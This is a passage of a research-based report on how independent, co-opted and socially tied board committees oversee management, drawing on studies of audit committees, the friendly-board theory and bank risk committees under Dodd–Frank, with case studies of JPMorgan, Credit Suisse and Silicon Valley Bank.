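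A successful chief executive may stay long enough to appoint many directors and also deserve higher pay. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain their main results, but a change in a company's fortunes still could. They therefore used another natural experiment. In 2002 the exchanges proposed that a majority of every listed company's directors be independent, a reform meant to weaken chief executives' hold on their boards. Companies that fell short mostly recruited new independent directors, which increased co-option because these directors joined under the sitting chief executive. Coles and colleagues still found broadly the same effects, though other reforms of the time also changed how boards worked, and separating their effects required further assumptions.

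Something similar may have happened under the 1999 rule. In Kim and Klein's sample, non-complying companies with only two independent directors had added almost two more on average by 2002. These new directors would count as co-opted if the chief executive had not changed. Kim and Klein did not measure co-option, so it is only a guess at why the rule did so little.

Coles and colleagues studied whole boards, and decisions in which the chief executive had a strong personal interest. Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, applied the same idea to audit committee members. Companies with a larger share of co-opted members had more misstatements in their accounts and larger unexplained accruals. This evidence bears more directly on oversight committees because it concerns the work an audit committee exists to do.

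More recent research on whole boards has found the same pattern, but with weaker measures. In *Board co-option and audit quality*, Alharbi, Saeed and colleagues used 9,605 annual observations of American companies and found lower audit quality at those with co-opted boards. They measured quality by the fees a company paid its auditor and by whether it hired one of the four largest accounting firms. A low fee can mean a superficial audit, but it can also mean simple accounts. The link between co-option and lower audit quality was weaker at companies with stronger governance in other respects.

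### Friends on the committee

Co-option counts every director who joined under the chief executive the same way, whether a close friend or a stranger from a recruiter's list. Sarbanes–Oxley does not specifically address friendship, according to Cooley's *Clubby Ties Bind Audit Committee Members and Executives*, a law firm's summary of research on the subject. A board also might not count belonging to the same golf club as a material relationship.

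Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, studied roughly 2,000 American companies from 2004 to 2008, after the law had required formal independence. According to Cooley, almost 40% of the audit committee members at these companies had social ties to the chief executive. Bruynseels and Cardinaels distinguished friendship ties, such as belonging to the same club or charity board, from ties formed through "advice networks" of professional contacts.

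Companies whose committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive bought fewer services from their auditors and engaged in more earnings management. Their auditors were also less likely to issue going-concern warnings or report weaknesses in internal controls. When auditors did report weaknesses, they were more likely to report them late, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants. Ties through advice networks showed no such harm, so knowing the chief executive does not in itself seem to be the problem.

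Better financial health is not a very convincing explanation for the fewer warnings, because these companies also managed their earnings more. It is less clear whether the friendships caused the poor oversight. Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest that chief executives who want to control their company's reporting may choose friends because friends are less likely to "rock the boat" in a dispute with the auditor. If so, the friendships partly reflect the chief executive's intentions. They could still weaken oversight, because a chief executive would have little reason to choose friends if they behaved like everyone else.

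Experiments can separate the two, because the researcher assigns the friendships. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, gave directors a decision about cutting research spending that also affected the chief executive's bonus. Their results suggest that friendship can impair directors' objectivity, and that disclosure can make this worse. Directors made deeper cuts and allowed higher bonuses when the company disclosed the friendship than when it did not. In a second experiment, shareholders were more likely to agree with the cuts if they knew about the friendship. Perhaps directors feel freer to favour a friend once they have declared the tie. A hypothetical case cannot reproduce years of real friendship or the risk of a lawsuit, but the result counts against Bruynseels and Cardinaels's proposal that the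 law require more disclosure of social ties.

### How chief executives still influence appointments

Under the rules that followed Sarbanes–Oxley, chief executives may not sit on the nominating committee of a listed company, but many still influence who joins the board. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites two sets of interviews with directors conducted after the reform. In interviews by Cohen and colleagues, 73% of the directors said that chief executives influence the choice of audit committee members. In those by Clune and colleagues, 53% reported significant influence over the nomination of new directors. Shareholders almost always elect the candidates the company proposes.

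A formal role in nominations may matter less than these figures suggest. In Agrawal and Chadha's data from before the reform, the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or the company had no such committee, at 80% of the companies that restated their earnings and 82% of those that did not. But a feature shared by four in five companies can hardly distinguish good committees from bad ones, and it does not show whom the chief executive chose.

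If accounting experts are the members most likely to find a problem, a chief executive who wants freedom over the accounts has reason to keep them off the audit committee. Bedford and colleagues examined how chief executives' power relates to these appointments, using 21,039 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored power by formal position, shareholding, expertise, prestige and social ties to the nominating committee. In a given year, the average company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee. That chance was about 3 percentage points lower, or almost a quarter, under a fairly strong chief executive (the 75th percentile of power) than under a fairly weak one (the 25th).

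The experts on powerful chief executives' audit committees were also less likely to combine long experience and high standing with social independence from the chief executive, and those who did were less likely to chair the committee. Without such experts, companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to use accruals to meet or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts.

Experts might be avoiding domineering chief executives. If so, they should be more willing to join when the company has a good reputation or a low risk of lawsuits, and those who join anyway should leave more often or demand higher fees. Bedford and colleagues found none of these patterns. They did find that the chief executive's social ties to the nominating committee were an important reason experts were missing. These results make avoidance less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody records the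 invitations that experts turn down.

Public criticism can force a different choice. In 2012, after Groupon, which sells discount vouchers online, restated its financial results, critics faulted it for having no accounting expert on its audit committee. Within months it appointed Robert Bass, a former vice chair of the accounting firm Deloitte, to chair the committee.

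## What insiders know and outsiders are not told

The research on audit committees supports choosing members who owe little to the chief executive. But such members often know little about the company beyond what he tells them, and he may tell them less because they are independent. In the earlier formula, independence might raise a (action) but lower d (detection).

### The theory of friendly boards

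The strongest argument for overlap comes from a mathematical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005; final version published 2007). In the model, a board advises the chief executive on his plans and also monitors him, overruling him when he prefers a project that is bad for the owners. The same directors do both jobs, so when they monitor him they know everything he told them as advisers.

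The argument depends on four assumptions. First, the chief executive dislikes interference, perhaps because he enjoys being in charge or because his subordinates would respect him less if the board overruled him. Second, he likes advice, because it improves his project and leaves the choice with him. Third, the board is better at both advising and intervening when it knows more. Fourth, the board relies on him for knowledge specific to the company, such as which projects are realistic.

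The chief executive first learns which set of projects is worth studying and decides whether to tell the board. The directors have time to study only one set, so if he says nothing and they cannot find out for themselves, they learn nothing useful. The board then tries to take over the choice of project, and a more independent board tries harder. If it fails, he chooses the project after hearing its advice.

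He will share what he knows if

A ≥ p × L

where A is the value to him of better advice, p is the increase in the chance of a takeover once the board knows what he knows, and L is what he loses if an informed board takes over. Since p rises with independence, he may confide in a friendly board and say nothing to a tough one. The owners may then be better off with the friendly board.

Suppose a chief executive wants to build a factory. His plan is worth $100 million to the owners as it stands and $110 million if he improves it with informed advice. An informed board that took over would choose a version worth $120 million. An uninformed board could only reject the plan, which would leave the owners with $90 million. The advice is worth $3 million to the chief executive, and losing control would be as bad for him as losing $10 million.

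If he shares what he knows, there is a 20% chance that a friendly board will take over. That costs him $2 million on average, less than the advice is worth, so he shares it. The owners get 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 120, or $112 million. With a tough board, the chance is 60% and the average cost to him is $6 million, so he keeps quiet. The tough board then knows only that his plans are usually better than doing nothing, so it approves this one, and the owners get $100 million.

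Now suppose he wants to buy a rival for far more than it is worth because he wants to run a larger company. The purchase would leave the owners with $40 million. He expects the directors to slant any advice against the deal, so it is useless to him and he informs neither board. But both boards know his weakness for such deals. The friendly board rejects the deal 20% of the time and the tough board 60%, so the owners get $50 million with the friendly board and $70 million with the tough one. Even if he told the friendly board everything, the owners would get only $56 million.

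| Average value to the owners, $ million | Friendly board | Tough board | Tough board that has full information anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild conflict (the factory) | 112 | 100 | 116 |
| Sharp conflict (the rival) | 50 | 70 | 88 |

The last column assumes that the tough board can learn everything without the chief executive's help. That board does best in both cases, because friendliness is useful here only as a way to get information.

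Adams and Ferreira leave sharp conflicts out of their main analysis. They assume that the two sides' aims are close enough for the board's advice to be useful, since otherwise only monitoring could add value. Even then, if directors can often find out the facts for themselves, the owners may prefer a fully independent board to a friendly one, even though the chief executive will tell it nothing. They also assume that owners cannot punish him for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need.

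The argument is even weaker for a committee that only approves or refuses. Such a committee gives no advice, so A is zero, and an executive who values control has no reason to confide in it unless it never intervenes. Adams and Ferreira show that separating advising from monitoring, as in countries where companies have both a management board and a supervisory board, removes the chief executive's reason to withhold information from his advisers. They note that an American audit committee already does some of a supervisory board's work.

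Gregor and Michaeli (2024) point out that chief executives can also influence which facts are collected, for example by choosing the team that investigates a company they want to buy. A chief executive might then report the findings honestly to a friendly board, even though the investigation was one-sided.

### Outside directors at companies that are hard to understand

Researchers can't observe what a chief executive withholds, so Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, asked whether outside directors do worse at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. They rated a company as hard to understand if few stock analysts published profit forecasts for it, if those forecasts differed widely, or if they were far from the actual profit.

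The 1999 audit committee rule and the rules that followed the accounting scandals again created a natural experiment. Duchin and colleagues compared changes in performance between 2000 and 2005 at companies that had to add independent directors with changes at companies that already complied. In a 2007 draft, they reported that non-compliers made up 36% of the sample and estimated that the rules raised the share of outsiders on those companies' boards by about 11 percentage points, or about one seat on a typical board of ten.

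*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) gives the published results for an increase of 10 percentage points. Among the quarter of companies easiest to understand, return on assets (profit divided by total assets) was 1.3 points higher and the annual share return was 3.8 points higher. Among the quarter hardest to understand, return on assets was 1.7 points lower and the annual share return was 2.4 points lower. Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, was 8.1% higher in the first group and 15.8% lower in the second.

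Across all companies, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Gains at some companies and losses at others could also help explain why Kim and Klein found no average benefit from the 1999 rule.

These effects are surprisingly large for one seat in ten, so they call for caution. The method assumes that the new rules affected the non-compliers differently only through their boards. That would be wrong if, for example, the other new accounting requirements were unusually expensive for hard-to-understand companies with insiders on their audit committees. Tung adds that directors see papers that analysts never see, so a board may understand a company that analysts find baffling. Managers also affect analysts' forecasts by deciding how much to tell the analysts.

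Some companies seem to make a small allowance for this problem when they choose directors. By one of the study's estimates, the share of independent directors was only 2.7% lower at the companies hardest for outsiders to learn about than at the easiest.

### Insiders on finance committees

If insiders contribute knowledge, they should be most useful where a committee makes business decisions. Klein (1998), in *Firm Performance and Board Committee Structure*, studied the finance and investment committees of company boards, which review matters such as borrowing and large projects. Companies with a larger percentage of insiders on these committees had higher profits and stock returns, although the make-up of the whole board had little connection with performance. Companies that substantially increased the percentage of insiders on these committees had higher stock returns and returns on investment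 than companies that reduced it.

Klein reads this as support for the idea that insiders give boards valuable information about long-term investments. But the higher returns came in the same period as the change in membership, so the returns may have led to the change. A board has good reason to give executives more seats when they are doing well, and may take seats away when its investments have gone badly.

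More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *The Upside of Finance Committees and Why Firms Create Them* (2021) links fully independent finance committees to more efficient investment and better mergers. Companies choose their finance committees freely, so a selection effect could explain either result. It is therefore uncertain whether insiders improve even the decisions where their knowledge should help most.

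Friendliness also has drawbacks. Tung describes a study by Hwang and Kim of the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005, which identified directors who shared a background with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or a home region. Among companies with formally independent audit committees, the chief executive's bonus was $734,000 higher on average if at least one committee member had such ties to him. The average bonus was $2.6 million. The extra pay that Hwang and Kim attributed to social ties went with slightly lower profits in the following years, although the owners should have gained if the chief executive confided in these directors and got better advice as a result.

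### When committees of outsiders take over the work

The reforms that followed Enron changed who sits on boards and shifted more of directors' meetings to committees made up entirely of outside directors. *Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) reports that these committees accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010. The paper concludes that giving them formal authority can impair communication and decisions. Adams also co-wrote the friendly-board theory.

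In their 2016 draft, Adams and colleagues measured this by using software to extract the number of board and committee meetings from companies' annual statements to shareholders, which gave more than 30,000 annual observations. They calculated the share of each director's meetings that took place in committees without insiders, then averaged those shares across the board. For example, if eight outsiders each attend eight board meetings and eight meetings of an all-outsider committee, and two executives attend only the board meetings, the outsiders score 50%, the executives score zero, and the board's average is 40%.

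Adams and colleagues tested whether separation leaves outside directors less informed by looking at directors' purchases of their own company's shares. A director who knows more should buy at better moments. When the separation measure was one standard deviation higher, the share price reaction to outside directors' purchases was 0.36 percentage points weaker over two days, and the shares they bought did worse over the next six months. Insiders' purchases showed the reverse pattern, which is consistent with insiders keeping more information to themselves.

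This is the most direct evidence that outsiders who meet alone learn less, but it is still indirect. The timing of a share purchase reflects what a director knows about the company's prospects, and a director who knows little about next year's sales could still know about a fault in the accounts. New rules may also have made outside directors more careful about trading on what they knew.

The draft also reports that average Tobin's q fell by 4.1% after the reforms, and that investors welcomed acquisitions less at companies with more separation. The financial crisis came in the years after the reforms, which makes it difficult to compare before and after, although Adams and colleagues used several statistical methods to isolate the effect of separation. Their meeting counts also matter for the natural experiments, because Kim and Klein, and Duchin and colleagues, treated companies that already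 complied with the new rules as a group that the reforms had left largely alone. Committee meetings rose from about 11 to about 20 a year in total, and by nearly as much at those companies as at the ones that did not already comply.

Outsiders who spend their time checking on managers may also have less time to learn about the business. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) defined monitoring as intense when most of a board's independent directors sat on at least two of its three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, and their companies had less excessive executive pay and less earnings management. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less. Judging by the companies' market value, owners seem to have lost more from poor advice than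 they gained from better monitoring, particularly where the business was complex.

Boards may monitor more when a company is already in difficulty, which would make monitoring look more harmful than it is. In *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, Faleye and colleagues still say that boards did their oversight duties best when they put substantial resources into them. The results therefore give owners a reason to limit monitoring, but they do not show that insiders would monitor better.

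### Value to owners and harm to the public

Most of these studies measure a board's performance by what it does for the owners. Many committees in this report have to protect other people, such as patients, research subjects or residents of a town near a factory. A decision that benefits the owners can harm those people.

Suppose a chemical company can save $30 million by leaving out a backup valve, but doing so creates a 1% chance of a leak that would do $10 billion of damage to the nearby town. The company would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, so the owners' expected loss from a leak is $5 million and their expected net gain is $25 million. The town's expected loss, after compensation, is $95 million. A well-informed board that cared only about the owners would leave out the valve, and a researcher who measured profits or Tobin's q would probably count that decision as a success.

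The chief executive has no reason to hide the plan from that board, because he and the owners want the same thing, but he has strong reason to hide it from a committee that would insist on the valve. In the theory's terms, a committee that protects the public is often in sharp conflict with management, even when management serves the owners faithfully. Adams and Ferreira consider boards whose aims differ from the owners', such as German supervisory boards with seats for workers, and find that a board gives better advice when its aims are closer to the manager's. But a committee that moved closer to management to learn about the valve might no longer object to leaving it out.

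Rare disasters are also easy to miss in a short study. If a cost saving creates a 2% chance of an accident each year, about 90% of the companies that adopt it will have no accident in five years. In a study that ran from 2000 to 2005, most of them would look more profitable.

Some of these findings apply to oversight committees better than others. The share purchases were a measure of what outsiders knew, not of whether they served the owners, and an outsider who hears less about the company's prospects may well hear less about its dangers. The decline in innovation under intense monitoring is ambiguous, because stopping a dangerous product would produce the same decline. Reducing earnings management is closer to an oversight committee's purpose, and boards with more outsiders at work on monitoring did better at it. Pooled research on corporate misconduct, including breaches that harm customers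 and the public, also supports independence.

### A seat for insiders or a right to information

An organization can make up for what outside committee members don't know by giving insiders seats, but insiders bring their loyalties and votes as well as their knowledge. To avoid this, it can instead keep the committee independent and give it the right to see files, question employees and hire its own staff.

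There is little evidence for giving insiders committee seats. It consists mainly of Klein's results on finance committees, which later research contradicts, and a weak indication from Agrawal and Chadha that having a chief financial officer on the audit committee might help. Neither study concerns physical danger. The insiders in these studies are also mostly senior executives, whereas the person who knows about a faulty valve may be an engineer several levels below them who would be afraid to mention it in front of them.

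Insiders can contribute what they know without having a vote. The 2016 draft by Adams and colleagues draws on a theory by Li, Rosen and Suen, in which two people with different aims each distort what they tell the other, but even distorted information is better than none. A board loses this information when it sends a decision to a separate committee. It could instead let everyone join the discussion but count only the committee members' votes, much as American animal research committees do when a member has a stake in a study. Adams and colleagues also cite theories in which people who already agree have little reason to gather facts that are hard to get, because they have nobody to persuade. This suggests that outsiders may gather more information if they expect insiders to argue with them.

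The best evidence for a right to information is Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors improve performance when information about the company is easy to get. But they compared companies that were already easy to understand with companies that were not, so they did not show that opening a hard-to-understand company's files would make its outside directors effective.

*Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* makes this more plausible. It also used a rule that forced companies to add independent directors. At the affected companies, the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed, and managers' disclosures changed to some extent. The study concludes that companies can adjust their transparency to suit their directors. If so, companies partly choose how much outsiders know, and a rule or a determined board can change that.

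A right to see files is of little use to committee members who do not know what to ask for. The owners in Adams and Ferreira's model cannot punish silence for the same reason. Expertise helps, which may explain Agrawal and Chadha's result on financial experts. Members also need time, and the Indian bank boards, with their crowded agendas, could not have read many more files. Staff can read for a committee if they understand the business and do not depend entirely on its managers for their careers. The chief risk officer of a large American bank, who answers partly to the risk committee, can do this.

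## Staff, reporting lines and legal mandates: bank risk committees

A bank's traders and lenders take new risks every day, but its directors meet a few times a year, so the board's risk committee depends on staff to tell it what the bank could lose. Those staff usually work for the executives who take the risks. American law has required many banks to have both a risk committee and a chief risk officer, which lets researchers test whether having both makes banks safer.

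### From the trading desk to the board

Suppose a trader at a large bank buys $2 billion of corporate bonds. The bank's risk staff, who work apart from the trading desk, estimate how much the desk could lose. They often calculate its value at risk, a loss that the desk should exceed on only, say, one trading day in a hundred. If that figure is $40 million and the desk's limit is $30 million, the staff tell the chief risk officer that the desk has breached its limit.

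The chief risk officer combines such figures from across the bank. A committee of senior executives usually sees them first and decides whether the desk must sell some of the bonds or may have a higher limit. The board's risk committee then receives a summary. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) reports that at Fifth Third, an Ohio bank, the chief risk officer gave the committee a monthly report of key measures, attended its meetings and spoke to its chair about every other week. The committee at KeyCorp, another Ohio bank, met six times a year. It set how much risk the bank would accept in each line of business, and the chief risk officer designed controls to match.

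Information can go missing at each step. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to play down a position that usually makes money but could occasionally lose a great deal. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that the risk staff have to choose a model without a standard rulebook like the one accountants use. Figures for the whole bank can hide a dangerous position in one part of it. If the executives respond to a breach by raising the limit, the next summary may show no breach.

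The chief risk officer's reporting line matters most when the officer needs to warn directors about a business the chief executive favours. An officer who answers only to the chief executive takes a personal risk by giving that warning. An officer who also reports to the risk committee has a recognized way to raise the subject, though the chief executive may still influence the officer's pay and career.

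### What the Dodd–Frank Act required

In 2006, before the financial crisis, 24 of the 61 large banks in Stulz and colleagues' sample had a risk committee. In July 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act made the committee compulsory for publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, which had to have one by July 2015. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer by January 2015. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

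According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the rules required a risk committee separate from the audit committee, with an independent chair and quarterly meetings. All its members had to understand risk management, and one had to have experience of managing risk.

Congress put the risk committee requirement among rules meant to keep the financial system stable, according to Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*. It had also considered a bill that would have required risk committees at public companies in every industry to protect shareholders. The difference matters because shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else.

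### The standing of the chief risk officer

The best-known evidence for strong risk oversight is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). They used mostly annual filings to build an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 listed banks from 1994 to 2009. These banks held 78% of the assets of the American banking system in 2007.

Four of the index's six parts record whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two record whether any independent member of the board committee that dealt with risk had experience in banking or finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical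 method that gives most weight to parts that tend to rise and fall together.

Many banks had a chief risk officer but gave the post little standing. Across all banks and years, about 81% had a chief risk officer, but only about 21% had one who was among their five best-paid executives. Fewer than a third had an independent committee member with financial experience.

The main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). This fall averaged 4.7%.

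Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller proportion of bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time.

A selection effect could explain part of this, because a cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Banks seem to have lasting attitudes to risk. Those with the highest tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards, and they had lower scores over the following decade. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes these lasting differences, but a board that becomes more cautious might cut the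 bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think that this happens and that strong controls also reduce risk. Their further tests suggest that changes in caution cannot explain the whole result.

Only two of the index's six parts concern the risk committee, so the index is better evidence for a powerful risk officer than for a committee. None of the six parts covers whom the officer reports to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, and that having a risk committee made no difference.

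They also cite less encouraging work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, which found that between 1995 and 2010, banks that hired a chief risk officer took on more risk, judging by their use of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Pernell and colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", the tendency to behave less carefully after doing something that seems responsible.

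### Banks that had to add a committee

The Dodd–Frank Act allows a cleaner test of a risk committee's effect, because some banks created one only when the law required it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues identified 52 banks above the $10 billion threshold both when Congress passed the Act and in 2014. Of these, 38 had a committee in 2010 and 14 did not. All 52 also faced the Act's other new rules, such as stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. If those rules affected both groups equally, comparing the groups should isolate the effect of the committee.

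The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day. This volatility fell sharply in both groups after the Act. It fell more at the banks that already had a committee, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison could understate the benefit of a committee, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had one and so had further to fall afterward. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant effect on volatility when they left out 2008 and 2009. They also found no effect when they compared banks just above and below the $10 billion line, using those with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets.

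At banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, volatility surprisingly rose relative to the comparison banks, by 23% of the median. But only four banks had to appoint one, and the effect disappeared without the crisis years.

The researchers later extended their data to 2018. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarizes 120 estimates of the effect of the committee or the chief risk officer on five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the estimates, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance alone could produce that many significant reductions.

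Jiang and Ji (2023), in *Risk management committee and bank performance*, studied the same law and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that setting up a risk committee reduced banks' risk, improved loan quality and raised profits. Independent members, more frequent meetings and a larger membership contributed to the reduction in risk, which was greater at banks with more varied assets.

Jiang and Ji used an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence that changes which banks have a committee. They attributed the accompanying change in risk to the committee. Suppose a law raises the share of affected banks with a committee by 50 percentage points, and their average risk falls by 4% compared with other banks. The estimated effect of a committee would be a reduction in a bank's risk of 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8%. But if stress tests under the same law caused three-quarters of the fall, the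 true effect would be a quarter of that estimate, or 2%.

The method therefore works only if the law did not affect the banks' relative risk in some other way, which is hard to be sure of with a law as broad as Dodd–Frank. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2023) found that risk and profits rose and compliance costs fell at large banks whose regulation was changed by the 2018 law. That law altered much more than the committee requirement, so the finding suggests that other parts of bank regulation affect risk.

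The comparison by Balasubramanyan and colleagues handles this problem better, because both groups of banks were subject to the Act. But with only 14 banks, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Jiang and Ji's findings about independence and meetings should also be read with caution, because the law set only minimum standards and the banks chose how far to exceed them. A bank whose committee meets twelve times a year instead of four may be more careful in other ways.

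Requiring banks to have separate audit and risk committees may have improved their financial reporting. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2021), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, found that banks' financial reports got better after the Act imposed this requirement. They attribute the improvement to audit committees having a smaller and simpler workload.

### Volunteers and experts

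Stulz and colleagues give a reason to expect little from a law requiring banks to have a risk committee. A bank that lends mainly to local families and shops can judge most of its risks from its accounts, which the audit committee already oversees, but a bank that trades derivatives needs forecasts of its possible losses and directors with the time and skill to check how the staff produce them. If boards act in their shareholders' interests, most banks that need a risk committee will create one without a law. Before the Act, larger and more complex banks were indeed more likely to have one, as were banks with less capital to absorb losses.

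Even a good committee won't necessarily make a bank safer, because directors who trust the bank's risk figures may let it take more risk. Stulz and colleagues therefore also looked at the Sharpe ratio, which measures the reward for risk as a share's return minus the return on a safe investment, divided by the share's volatility. If a safe investment pays 2% and a bank's share returns 10% with a volatility of 20%, the ratio is 0.4. If the bank doubles its volatility without raising its return, the ratio falls to 0.2.

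The researchers treated banks that added a committee before 2010 as volunteers and those that added one later as forced, though some of the later group may have been responding to the crisis instead. The forced banks showed no reduction in risk after adding a committee. The volunteers had lower tail risk but more volatile shares and lower returns, so the abstract's description of them as lower-risk is only partly right.

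Expertise made more difference among the volunteers. Committee members counted as experts if they had relevant experience at another company, such as serving on its risk committee or as its chief financial officer, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. Going from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets. That is a large difference, since bad loans averaged 0.5% of assets at banks with a committee in 2006. Volunteers whose committees had more expertise also had higher Sharpe ratios.

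At banks forced to have a risk committee, by contrast, more expertise on the committee was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits. Boards that wanted a committee may have listened more to its experts. Or banks that were improving overall may have both recruited experts and made better loans.

Large banks that had a risk committee in 2006 had no lower volatility, no fewer bad loans and no better share returns during the crisis in 2007 and 2008 than those without one. This fits with Ellul and Yerramilli's results if the benefit came from the risk officer's standing, which a bank could raise with or without a separate committee.

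Stulz and colleagues also asked whether chief executives with more co-opted boards avoided having a risk committee. The link was weak and appeared only when the researchers included all their explanatory factors at once. Among banks in general, co-option had no clear connection with the committee's expertise. A chief executive who has brought in most of the directors may have little to fear from a committee drawn from them.

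### What the chairs say

One of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours each on average. All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact in the company named the chief risk officer. One chair said that no chief risk officer at a big bank could keep the job if the committee's chair came to doubt the officer's honesty. If that is true, the reporting line gives the committee some power over the officer's career.

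The researchers also had two AI language models classify the 14 bank transcripts. In every transcript with a clear answer, the chair or another committee member spoke to the chief risk officer outside board meetings without the chief executive. Most committees also held private sessions with the officer. The officer reported to the committee in some form in all 12 sets of written committee rules that the researchers examined, but only 63% of the chairs who gave a clear answer described such a reporting line, according to the models' classifications.

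The chairs reported rarely disagreeing with management about risk policy, with an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Like a low refusal rate, this could be a sign either that they influence management or that they defer to it.

The chairs estimated that regulatory matters, including preparing for inspections and dealing with problems that inspectors had found, took up 54% of meeting time on average. One of the two language models classified 38% of the clear answers as saying that this left enough time for new risks, and the other classified 75% that way.

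Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees are not rubber stamps. The interviews describe specific, regular contacts, which supports the claim that chairs gather information without going through the chief executive. They are much weaker evidence that the committees constrain banks, because a chair can speak to the risk officer every week and still approve everything.

The chairs also had reasons to describe themselves as diligent, and the researchers did not compare their accounts with those of the risk officers or chief executives. Only 19 of the 203 companies on the initial list took part, and the chair of a passive committee would have had less reason to volunteer. In an earlier version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) disclosed their own ties to the industry. One chaired a bank's board, another consulted for financial institutions, and a third had worked as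 a governance consultant and expert witness in banking.

### Three failures

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The bank already had a risk committee and a chief risk officer. The London office also had its own chief risk officer and risk staff, so the people best placed to warn early worked inside the business taking the risk.

Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that the London office had misinformed senior managers, who then misinformed the risk committee. He said it was "a little unrealistic" to expect the committee to catch the problem, Bank Director reports. Dimon had an interest in blaming the London office, and his account does not show how hard the directors tried to find out more.

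The directors were not well equipped to question what they heard. One of the committee's three members ran a natural history museum, another ran a manufacturing and technology company, and the third had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. In July 2012, two months after the loss, the bank added the retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG. This evidence suggests that the committee failed mainly at detecting problems.

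Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, collapsed. Archegos had made large bets on share prices with borrowed money, and Credit Suisse had extended it credit. Citing the report of an inquiry by the bank's board, Wishnick writes that the risk committee of the bank's American business allowed this reckless lending.

According to Wishnick, the Federal Reserve's 2023 order found that Credit Suisse had not corrected breaches of its internal risk rules or kept adequate data systems. These failures by managers suggest that somebody in the bank could have warned the directors, but not that anybody did. It is therefore less certain whether this committee ignored the danger or never learned how large it was.

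The risk committee at Silicon Valley Bank knew much more. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 if new bonds pay 4%. The bank had also bought hedges, contracts that would gain value if rates rose and offset part of such a loss.

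Interest rates rose quickly in 2022. In April, the bank breached an important limit on its interest-rate risk. The committee let staff change how they calculated the limit, which made the breach disappear, instead of making managers reduce the risk. During the year it also approved managers' decisions to end hedges, which increased short-term profits but removed protection against further rate rises. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, according to FM magazine's *Why risk management failures are not limited to banking*.

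In late 2022, the committee allowed the bank to transfer $294 million to its parent company, which could use the money to pay shareholders. The bank failed about three months later, in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, lost about $16 billion. Wishnick's account relies on the Federal Reserve's review of the failure and, for the transfer, on allegations in a lawsuit by the FDIC.

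This committee had several features that researchers associate with lower risk. It included a former Treasury undersecretary and a former managing partner of a large accounting firm, and in the bank's last year it met far more often than most risk committees. In the formula's terms, it detected the danger but did not act on it.

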